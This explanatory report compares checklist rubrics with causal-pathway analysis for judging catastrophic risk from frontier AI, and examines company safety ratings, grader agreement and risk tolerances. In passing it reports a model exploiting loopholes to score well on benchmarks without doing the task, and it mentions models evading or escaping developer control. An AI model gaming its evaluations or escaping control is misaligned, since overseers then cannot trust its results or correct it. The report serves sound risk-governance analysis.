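# Checklists and causal pathways in assessing catastrophic risk from frontier AI

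## What does it mean to assess catastrophic risk by checklist or by pathway?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build these models and try to judge before release whether each one could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by attacking computer networks without a human directing it. Outsiders sometimes assess the models too. Assessors have two broad methods. They can use a checklist, marking each item on the same list for every model as present, absent or partly met. They can also assess risk by pathway, which means tracing the specific chains of events that could lead from the model to a harm and asking how likely and how bad each chain is.

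*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call for risk assessment but leave the method largely undefined. The code of practice under the EU act calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts have not agreed on what those are. Assessors therefore have to choose a method themselves, and their choice affects what the verdict can mean.

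### One model, assessed twice

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Larch, which writes software, browses the web and answers biology questions at graduate level. The company has published a safety framework, a policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

The first assessor has a list of twenty items. They include whether biological risks are tested, whether there is an outside audit, whether a named executive has the authority to stop a release, and whether the company has set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. She reads the framework and the published test results and scores each item 1, 0.5 or 0, for a total of 15 out of 20. Larch's developer loses a full mark for having no outside audit and half a mark for a vague threshold. A list that also described what earns each score and gave weights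 for combining the scores into a grade would be a rubric.

The second assessor starts by asking who might want to kill on a large scale and what stands in their way today. He picks someone with a biology degree, some money and no experience of growing viruses. That person would have to choose an agent, get hold of it, produce enough of it and release it. At each step, he asks how much Larch would help beyond a search engine and a textbook. This difference is called uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success, or in the harm done, from using the model. Suppose Larch helps little with choosing an agent but a good deal with producing it, where this novice would otherwise have given up. He then asks whether Larch's refusals, the company's monitoring of accounts or a supplier's checks on who is ordering would stop the person anyway. He concludes that production is the weak point, and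 that Larch raises the yearly chance of this chain ending in mass death from, say, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000.

Both assessors may have done their work well. If the company now hires an outside auditor, its score rises to 16, but the production step stays just as open, at least until the auditor finds it and someone acts. Blocking Larch from helping with production would lower the chance of catastrophe but leave the score at 15.

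### How much harm makes a catastrophe

The threshold varies with who is defining it. California's legislators wrote one into SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full; AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies. Catastrophic risk there means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of one of three kinds:

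- The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (CBRN for short).
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks that arise from information people can already find, in much the same form, outside general-purpose AI models. This exclusion writes a rough version of uplift into the law. The statute also defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

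Some researchers use higher thresholds. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, use 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, have in mind something like several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global order. An attack that killed 400 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall far short of the death toll in either paper.

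The threshold matters a lot to the pathway assessor because it sets where the chain has to end, and a chain ending in 50 deaths is probably much easier to complete than one ending in a million. It may matter little to the checklist assessor, since whether Larch's developer has an outside auditor does not depend on the death toll.

### Why a capability is not yet a risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is the damage that results. The pathway leads from the hazard to the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives a simple example in which the hazard is a model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin classifies the capability as a hazard because it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge of biology can serve a medical researcher or a terrorist.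 Chin acknowledges that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective.

Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI capabilities are sources of risk, and that a capability score is an input to a risk model, meaning a set of pathways with estimates of likelihood and severity. The score cannot be the model's output, because a score of 80% on a biology test doesn't measure how likely harm is or how severe it would be.

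Two copies of Larch with identical test scores and the same capability can pose different risks. The company might offer one through a monitored service and cut off suspicious accounts, but put the other online for anyone to download and modify. Different people would then have access to each copy, and different things could stop them from causing harm. Touzet and colleagues point out that analyses based on capability often miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose and the precise route to harm. They also note that benchmark scores are imperfect measures of capability. Anyone who argues straight from a test score to a catastrophe therefore assumes both that the score reflects the capability and that the capability determines the risk.

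Some AI risks involve no clear attacker, so Chin distinguishes risk modelling from "threat modelling", a term that implies one. A model that escapes its developer's control, for example, could start a pathway to harm that no human intended.

### Two methods for two different jobs

Risk managers usually divide an assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues add planning before these stages and mitigation after them. Koessler and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, searched an international standard and the practice of finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for risk assessment techniques. They found more than 100 and picked ten that AI companies could apply to catastrophic risks.

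| Stage | Question for the assessor | Techniques in Koessler and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What could go wrong, and what would be the source? | Scenario analysis, fishbone method, risk typologies and taxonomies |
| Analysis | How would it happen, and how likely is it? | Causal mapping, Delphi technique, cross-impact analysis, bow tie analysis, system-theoretic process analysis |
| Evaluation | Is the risk acceptable? | Checklists, risk matrices |

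Causal mapping is an analysis technique in which a group lists events connected with a problem, clusters them, draws arrows to show which events influence which, and then looks for feedback loops and for events at the centre of the map. The map normally doesn't include probabilities. Koessler and Schuett suggest estimating those with the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts independently, read each other's reasoning anonymously, and revise. To work out what would stop the harm, they suggest bow tie analysis, which uses a diagram of one bad event with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the safeguards in between. The second assessor of Larch was doing a little of all three.

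Checklists are a tool for evaluation, the stage at which an assessor compares a risk with the risk tolerance, which is the most risk that a developer or regulator will accept. Koessler and Schuett had in mind a fairly modest use, in which an employee facing a recurring decision, such as whether to publish a piece of research, answers set questions and follows a rule about when to stop or consult management. Using such a list to grade a whole company from outside is much more ambitious.

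This classification is only a rough guide. Koessler and Schuett took it from the standard IEC 31010, and they note that some techniques span several stages. Still, it shows that the methods were first meant for different jobs. People draw a causal map to find out how a harm might happen. They use a checklist to compare a case with an existing standard, so the checklist depends on earlier thinking about causes. Koessler and Schuett call risk taxonomies necessary for producing checklists, and the item "Are biological risks tested?" is on the list only because someone once thought through how a model could help a person make a weapon. The methods become competing options when an assessor bases the whole verdict on one of them, and Koessler and Schuett advise against relying on any single technique.

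### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is how consistently different assessors, or the same assessor repeating the assessment, reach the same result. Validity is how well the result measures the intended risk.

Ten people checking Larch's published results for the item about biological tests might all find a chapter on biology and tick yes. Their reliability would be perfect. But if the chapter describes a multiple-choice quiz on textbook facts, the ten ticks carry almost no information about the risk, because a lack of textbook facts was never what held the novice back. Ten virologists estimating the probability that Larch enables an outbreak might give answers ranging from one in a million to one in a hundred. They are estimating the right quantity, but if a regulator acts on one of those answers, the decision will depend mostly on which virologist gave it.

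Published rubrics can suffer from both problems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and they acknowledge that they checked for the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company could earn marks for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Alaga and colleagues warn that many criteria in their rubric are hard to measure objectively, which might lead to inconsistent scores. There seems to be a trade-off, because graders agree most easily on plain facts, such as whether an audit took place, and a company can often supply such facts without reducing any risk.

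### Policy, practice and model

When people disagree about how safe a company is, one may be judging its policy document, another what its staff actually do, and a third a particular model.

In AGORA's text of California's SB 53, publishing a framework and complying with it are separate duties for a large developer. The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results for each new frontier model it deploys. A company can do well on one of these duties and badly on another. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. Conversely, a company that manages risk carefully but documents little will score poorly if it is graded on its documents.

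Alaga and colleagues' rubric distinguishes policy from practice. Graders judge whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and separately whether the company will follow it. The second judgement is hard to make from public documents. Alaga and colleagues propose, among other methods, an audit with access to confidential information and key personnel. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also include company practices in third-party assessment.

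A company's policies and practices don't by themselves determine whether a given model is dangerous. Staff can follow an excellent framework exactly and still release a dangerous model because the framework doesn't cover the relevant route to harm. A weak model may be harmless even at a company with no framework. Pathway analysis starts from the model but must also consider practice, such as whether the monitoring team would catch Larch's novice. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including the tools and interfaces around the model.

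### The best case for each

Checklists suit a field with little historical data, where estimating the probability of an unprecedented event is partly guesswork. A regulator or journalist can often find out whether a company has an auditor. Because the list is the same for everyone, readers can compare companies and follow one company over time, and a company can see where it lost marks. It is hard to claim that a measure is impractical when a rival has already adopted it. A checklist can also cover factors that affect every pathway, such as whether anyone has the authority to stop a release.

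The case for pathways is more direct. The public wants to know whether a model will help to kill people, and a pathway estimate is an answer, however uncertain. Because the estimate comes in steps, a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the rest, and a developer can see which step to block. But an assessor needs both scenarios and estimates to get these benefits. According to Touzet and colleagues, scenarios alone cannot support real decisions about trade-offs, and estimates alone leave the picture of risk incomplete.

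## How does a scoring checklist reach a grade, and how consistent are the grades?

The assessor who gave Larch 15 out of 20 weighted every item equally and could give each one only one of three scores. People who grade real companies use more criteria, a finer scale and unequal weights, but still produce a single percentage or letter. How much that grade means depends on how they combined the scores and whether another assessor would have given the same ones.

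### From 65 criteria to one percentage

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. They read only the frameworks available in October 2025. They left out model cards and research papers because companies differ in how much they publish, and counting everything might have favoured the larger ones. They scored each company on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for a total of 780 scores.

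Each score takes one of seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, 50% means it shows a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means it is the best practice in the industry. The steps are smaller at the two ends because Stelling and colleagues think distinctions in the middle are inherently coarser.

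The criteria form a hierarchy under four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (which covers safeguards and security) and risk governance. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. In risk identification, for example, Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 25% for explaining which ones it left out, an average of 37.5% for known risks. It got 0% for looking for unknown risks and 28.5% for risk modelling. Known risks have a weight of 40%, unknown risks 20% and risk modelling 40%, so the dimension comes to 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4, or 26% after rounding. Anthropic scored 21%, 41% and 49% on the other three dimensions, so its overall score is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34%.

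Because the weights multiply at each level, some criteria count far more than others. Explaining which risks the framework leaves out counts for 5% of the grade (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5). Having a way to feed findings from red teams (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) into the company's risk models counts for 0.6%. Stelling and colleagues set the weights by how important they judge each criterion to be. For a few criteria, they take the higher of two scores instead of averaging, so a company that relies on a good outside evaluator can score as high as one that evaluates well itself.

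| Dimension | Anthropic | xAI | Median of twelve | Best of peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 16% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 16% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic came first and Cohere last, with 8%. The last column shows the ceiling, which is the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring company on every criterion. No company comes close to the overall ceiling of 54%, though each commitment behind it has already been written down by at least one company. In governance the median company is 55 points below the ceiling, which Stelling and colleagues read as a failure to adopt practices, such as board risk committees, that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In risk analysis even the ceiling is low, perhaps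 because nobody has worked out the methods yet.

All of these scores predate February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3 of its framework and removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and it also contains newer grades from a different set of graders.

### When strength in one place offsets absence in another

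xAI's overall score is (22 + 21 + 5 + 16) / 4 = 16%, close to the median of 18%. A reader who saw only the total would take xAI for a fairly typical company. Yet it scored 5% on risk treatment, which means that its framework contained almost nothing that would stop a harm the company had identified.

Averaging the four dimensions makes them interchangeable. If xAI raised its treatment score from 5% to 10%, its total would rise by 1.25 points. Raising its governance score from 16% to 21% would add the same amount, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

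Letting a high score on one part of a checklist offset a low score on another is reasonable when the parts back each other up. If a company both monitors accounts and trains its model to refuse, a strong version of one safeguard can make up for a weak version of the other. But risk identification, analysis and treatment are more like steps in a sequence. A company that has listed its risks carefully and estimated them well but does nothing about them hasn't reduced them. The second relationship seems more important for catastrophic risk, because an attacker needs only one open route and a good score elsewhere doesn't close it.

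A grader could instead report the lowest dimension score, which would give Anthropic 21% and xAI 5%. A milder option is the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores. That gives Anthropic 32% and xAI 14%, and any company with a zero in one dimension would get zero overall. Alaga and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote to their own rubric, to discourage very low scores and let some categories count for more. Their formula multiplies each category's score by a weight and then multiplies the results together. This does discourage very low scores, but it doesn't make any category count for more, because the weights combine into one constant that is the same for every company and so cannot change the ranking. The weights would have to be exponents for some categories to count for more.

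The plain average is a poor measure of whether a company could prevent a catastrophe, but it is easy to check and rises with progress in any dimension. It is more useful for tracking how much effort a company puts into its framework, because a dimension that is almost missing is then just one piece of information among several. Stelling and colleagues publish all the scores behind the average, so nobody has to rely on it alone.

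### Letter grades and expert panels

Alaga and colleagues proposed their rubric in 2024, when only four companies had published frameworks. It has seven criteria in three groups:

- Effectiveness, the judgement of the policy itself, covers credibility and robustness (whether the framework allows for uncertainty).
- Adherence, the judgement of practice, covers feasibility, compliance, and empowerment, meaning whether the staff responsible have the resources and independence to do the job.
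- Assurance covers transparency and external scrutiny.

Twenty-one indicators spell out the criteria. For robustness, the grader asks about safety margins, redundant safeguards, stress tests and regular revision. For credibility, the grader asks whether clear causal pathways explain how the framework would keep risks acceptable, whether empirical evidence supports those pathways and whether experts find them credible.

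Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. Each letter's description covers how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement and whether the effort matches the stakes. At D the effort does not match the stakes, at E it clearly does not, and at F it is far from matching them. Two careful readers could easily disagree about which of these applies, and Alaga and colleagues list this among six limitations, along with the lack of objective measures. They also say that few people have the expertise to apply the criteria, that the list is probably incomplete and that a company can learn from a bad grade what to improve but not how. The last limitation is that the rubric treats all seven criteria as equally important, though they probably are not. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise,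 which is partly why Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade.

The rubric paper graded no real company and illustrated its rubric with five invented frameworks. For real use, it suggests an audit, a Delphi study or a survey of independent experts, ideally more than twenty. Because the broad criteria were vague, Stelling and colleagues split them into more specific ones. They ask whether a framework has safety buffers, quantitative thresholds and defined stress tests, rather than whether it is robust.

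The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for real companies twice a year, relying on a panel of outside reviewers. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public sources and from a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets and sent these to the seven reviewers. Five are academics who work on AI, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on the subject. The others are Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in international governance, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy organisation Encode.

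Each reviewer grades the domains that match their expertise, using absolute standards, and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The staff then convert the grades to numbers on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. They average the reviewers' grades within each domain, then average the six domain scores.

| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
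| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Averaging also makes the overall grade harder to interpret. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, the domain about preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and a B+ for information sharing. Each counts for a sixth of its overall C+, as does the current harms domain, which includes watermarking and user privacy. The overall grade is therefore not really a grade for managing catastrophic risk, and the separate domain grades are more useful to a reader who cares about that.

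Letter grades also exaggerate small changes. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. Half a year later, it scored 2.28 and got a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The summer table marks this as a decline, though a drop of 0.03 grade points is surely too small to show whether the company got worse.

### Would another grader agree?

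SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, scores them far apart. The Future of Life Institute's panel has disagreed with each of these assessments at different times.

| Rating | What the graders looked at | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks, October 2025 | 20% | 21% |
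| AI Lab Watch | Company practice, including the framework | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks domain | C+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks domain | C | C- |

Much of the gap between the first two rows probably arises because the assessors graded different things. Stein-Perlman rated companies as a whole, with the framework as one component, and he also tracked the technical safety research they publish. SaferAI's researchers deliberately ignored research. A company that does serious safety work but writes a vague framework will therefore score better with Stein-Perlman than with SaferAI, and Google DeepMind seems to be such a company. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 12% on governance, partly because it refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

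The third row is harder to explain that way. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses the four indicators that SaferAI developed and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel of reviewers does the scoring. The indicators were already in place for the winter edition, published in December 2025, about two months after SaferAI's cut-off date. The panel and SaferAI's researchers were therefore judging nearly the same thing by nearly the same criteria. Yet the panel put Google DeepMind a full grade point ahead of Meta, while SaferAI's researchers had found the two practically tied. The panel also gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same grade, C+, while an early version of the SaferAI researchers' study had OpenAI at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%.

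Judgement must explain much of this difference. SaferAI uses fixed weights, while each panellist chooses their own, and a panellist who knows a company's research may read its framework more charitably. The summer grades are closer together, but they don't show who was right in the autumn, because Meta has since published a more detailed framework and the panel has gained a member.

The one-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind is too small to mean much. Raising a company's score on one of the most heavily weighted criteria by a single step, from 25% to 50%, adds 1.25 points to its total, which is enough to reverse the order.

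SaferAI's researchers also revised their study, which provides a rough test of how consistent their grading is. Most of the headline numbers barely changed between versions. Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21%, and the best-of-peers ceiling from 52% to 54%. But Microsoft's governance score fell from 42%, the second highest of the twelve, to 25%. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so Microsoft's score probably fell because the scoring or the weights changed. The drop takes about four percentage points off Microsoft's overall score, and the median overall score is only 18%. The revision may well have corrected a mistake, but a reader comparing Microsoft with Amazon on governance would have got quite different impressions from the two versions.

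A proper measure of reliability needs two people who score the same items without seeing each other's answers. The raw share of matching scores isn't enough, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Nine of the twelve frameworks got a zero for identifying unknown risks. Suppose two graders assign zeros at random to three quarters of the companies. They will agree on whether a company deserves a zero with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, without reading a word. The usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

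κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agreed 80% of the time, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 80% agreement would be less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

None of these raters reports such a statistic when describing its method. At SaferAI, one researcher scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the scores and reasons, and the four revised them until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues say there was little substantial disagreement. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers had already seen the first scorer's number and reasons, and people tend to stay close to a number they have seen. Only one person initially scored each framework on each criterion,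 so there are no independent pairs of scores from which to calculate kappa. AI Lab Watch is the work of one person. The Future of Life Institute has several people grade the same company, but it keeps individual grades confidential and publishes averages. Its 2.01 for Google DeepMind could mean that all the reviewers gave the company a C, or that some gave it a B and others a D.

Checking how consistent the grades are would take little work. Two people could independently score a random hundred of SaferAI's 780 pairs, and the Future of Life Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming who gave them. Until then, it seems sensible to trust large differences, such as Anthropic's 34% against Cohere's 8%, and to ignore small ones.

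It is easier to agree on whether a policy contains an element than on what grade it deserves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a table showing which policies contain which elements, with no scores or weights. For example, nine of the policies contain capability thresholds. Hardly anyone would dispute that count, but it doesn't show how strict the thresholds are.

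### What a high score is evidence of

SaferAI's researchers go further than METR's table by rewarding detail and the appearance of thoroughness, but they still grade what a company promises. xAI scored 75% on the criterion for publishing information about risk, even though it had released Grok 4 without a model card. That was the highest score any company got, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got it too. Google DeepMind scored 25% because its framework makes no commitment to publish system cards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who look at conduct as well as promises, gave Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing in summer 2026 and xAI a D.

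On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 38% on governance, compared with Meta's 15%. Perhaps the leaders could learn from G42, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier may write ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. They acknowledge that ratings could encourage safetywashing, where a company improves its documents to look safer than it is.

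Grading conduct is an improvement, but the Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft because they rarely disclose this. The Institute also has trouble telling a company with bad practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones. Some indicators measure cooperation or opinion more than safety. For example, a company can score higher in the information sharing domain by answering the Institute's survey, or by endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

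A more basic problem is that none of these grades reflects how dangerous the company's models are. Anthropic has the best grade in the index, but it also built Mythos, which, according to the same edition, found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. Mistral has the worst grade but may well pose less risk today because its models can do less. A reader who treats the grades as a measure of risk could rank the companies backwards.

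Giving each company a single grade also hides differences between its models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a scorecard by the startup Gray Swan, which tests how models behave on 17 benchmarks and disregards developers' promises. In 62.8% of cases, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task, one of the higher rates. Yet two of Google's newer models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they process, failing 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Behavioural tests have limits too, since cheating on a task is very different from causing mass death.

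Nobody can check these ratings against the outcome that matters most, because there hasn't been an AI catastrophe. A rater could at least test whether companies with higher scores keep more of their promises. Stelling and colleagues suggest further work on whether strong commitments go together with documented practice.

### Why publish such grades at all?

Disagreement between graders is less of a problem when readers can see where it comes from. Stelling and colleagues publish the criteria, the weights, a reason for every score and a suggestion for improvement. Anyone who thinks Google DeepMind deserved more than 12% for governance can look up which criteria it failed and argue about those, which isn't possible with a panel's average.

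The ratings are also a good way to catch changes in wording. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework included a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In version 3 the company replaced that figure with a reference to acceleration from "historical rates", and the names of three oversight councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. These edits are easy to miss, but someone answering the same 65 questions each time is likely to notice them. They lowered both companies' scores on the relevant criteria. Stelling and colleagues add that a company might change its public wording without changing what it does, or because it has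 learned that the old commitment was a bad one.

Comparisons over time are less reliable when graders set their own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a B for risk assessment in the winter index and a C+ in the summer one. The grades alone don't show whether the companies had become worse at testing their models or the reviewers had become stricter. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same half-year that it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally and reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Presumably the new framework's other merits, including commitments to third-party audits, outweighed that loss, but a single grade doesn't show the gains and losses separately.

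Grading with a checklist takes few people and little time compared with most alternatives. SaferAI needed four researchers and public documents, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had their evidence on June 3 for a report published in July. Neither group needed a company's permission, which matters as long as companies can refuse to let auditors in.

Stelling and colleagues expect the grades to change what companies do, because companies care about their reputation with regulators and potential employees. Some evidence suggests a modest effect on disclosure. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported for the Future of Life Institute that five leading companies had answered its survey for the first time, and called this a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in summer 2026, though xAI had stopped answering.

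Public grades were not enough to keep companies to their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), an article on the summer index, reported that the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger line. They might have retreated further without the grades. Several of the same companies did publish fuller frameworks over that period. A defender of ratings could credit the grades, but the law seems the likelier cause, since deadlines under American and European law were approaching.

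## What does a stated risk tolerance add to a rubric?

Anthropic came first in SaferAI's ratings with 34%, but the score doesn't show whether its models are safe enough to release, because the rubric has no pass mark. A stated risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company says it will accept, could provide one. An assessor could then ask whether a particular model stays below that level, as well as how many good practices the company has written down.

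### From a tolerance to a pass mark

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could use a risk tolerance to make a decision about a model. SaferAI later derived its 65 criteria from this proposal. The company first sets its tolerance, ideally as a probability and severity of harm over a given period. If it can't quantify the severity, it can describe a scenario and cap its probability. For example, it could accept at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

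Nobody can measure such a probability directly, so the company chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the risk that is usually a test score. It also chooses a key control indicator, which measures how well its safeguards work, such as how often users get past the model's refusals. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold, and the company must stop development until it does. In an example that Campos and colleagues label fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, needs level 3 protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

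The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on each other, so choosing any two fixes the third. Suppose Larch's developer accepts a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. Experts estimate that 20 criminal groups a year would try such an attack with Larch, and that at its current test score each would have a 0.5% chance of success if no safeguard stood in the way. That makes 0.1 successful attacks a year, or roughly a 10% chance of one. The share of attempts that the safeguards must stop is then:

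required share = 1 − tolerance / (attempts × chance of success) = 1 − 0.01 / (20 × 0.005) = 0.9

If a better model doubled each group's chance of success, the safeguards would have to stop 95% of attempts.

Everything in this calculation except the tolerance comes from a model of how the harm arises. A test score doesn't show how many groups would try an attack, or what else might stop them. If 60 groups tried instead of 20, Larch could meet both of its thresholds exactly and still carry a 3% risk, three times the tolerance.

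Campos and colleagues suggest choosing tests with a specific harm in mind. For example, experts in a Delphi survey could work out which hacking tasks a model would have to manage to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. A score on those tasks would then correspond to a definite change in the risk of harm, unlike a score on an ordinary benchmark. But Campos and colleagues acknowledge that the field doesn't yet understand in detail how the harms would come about, and that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk within a tolerance.

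They also think regulators should set the tolerance. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Until someone sets a similar limit for AI, they want companies to set their own and publish it.

### Marks for having a tolerance

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published scores for five companies on a sheet that follows this chain. Three equally weighted criteria cover whether a company has defined a tolerance, and together make up 80% of the tolerance score. The other 20% is for how the company arrived at its tolerance, for example by consulting the public.

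| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined at least in words | 25% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Defined at least partly in numbers | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Defined fully in numbers, as probability times severity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Process for setting it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tolerance score | 7% | 16% | 3% | 24% | 57% |

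xAI's first three scores average about 71%, and 80% of that is 57%. Anthropic's average about 8%, which comes to 7%.

The score only rewards stating a limit, so the fact that xAI scored eight times higher than Anthropic does not show that it was better at keeping risk within limits. A company that announced it would accept a 50% chance per year of a million deaths would deserve full marks on the first three criteria, for a total of 80%. A company could also state a sensible tolerance, release a model that exceeds it and keep the same score.

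The sheet also seems to contain an error that lowered xAI's score. By the sheet's own weights, xAI's individual scores for risk indicators come to 56%, but the listed subtotal is 33%. Correcting this row for all five companies raises xAI's total score for risk analysis and evaluation from 31% to about 36%, which puts xAI in first place instead of Meta. xAI would then lead largely because of numbers that it had offered only as examples.

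### What became of xAI's thresholds

By July 2025, xAI had published only a draft framework (xAI, 2025). In it, xAI promised to focus on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The severity is clear, but "non-trivial" hardly specifies a probability. The draft also listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. Each had a threshold of "X%", to be settled later, with an example.

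| Test | Example threshold | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 15% | 35.4%, best AI models in January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology) | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA (correcting laboratory protocols) | 50% | 79%, human experts |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4%, average expert |
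| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35%, leading model in 2024 |
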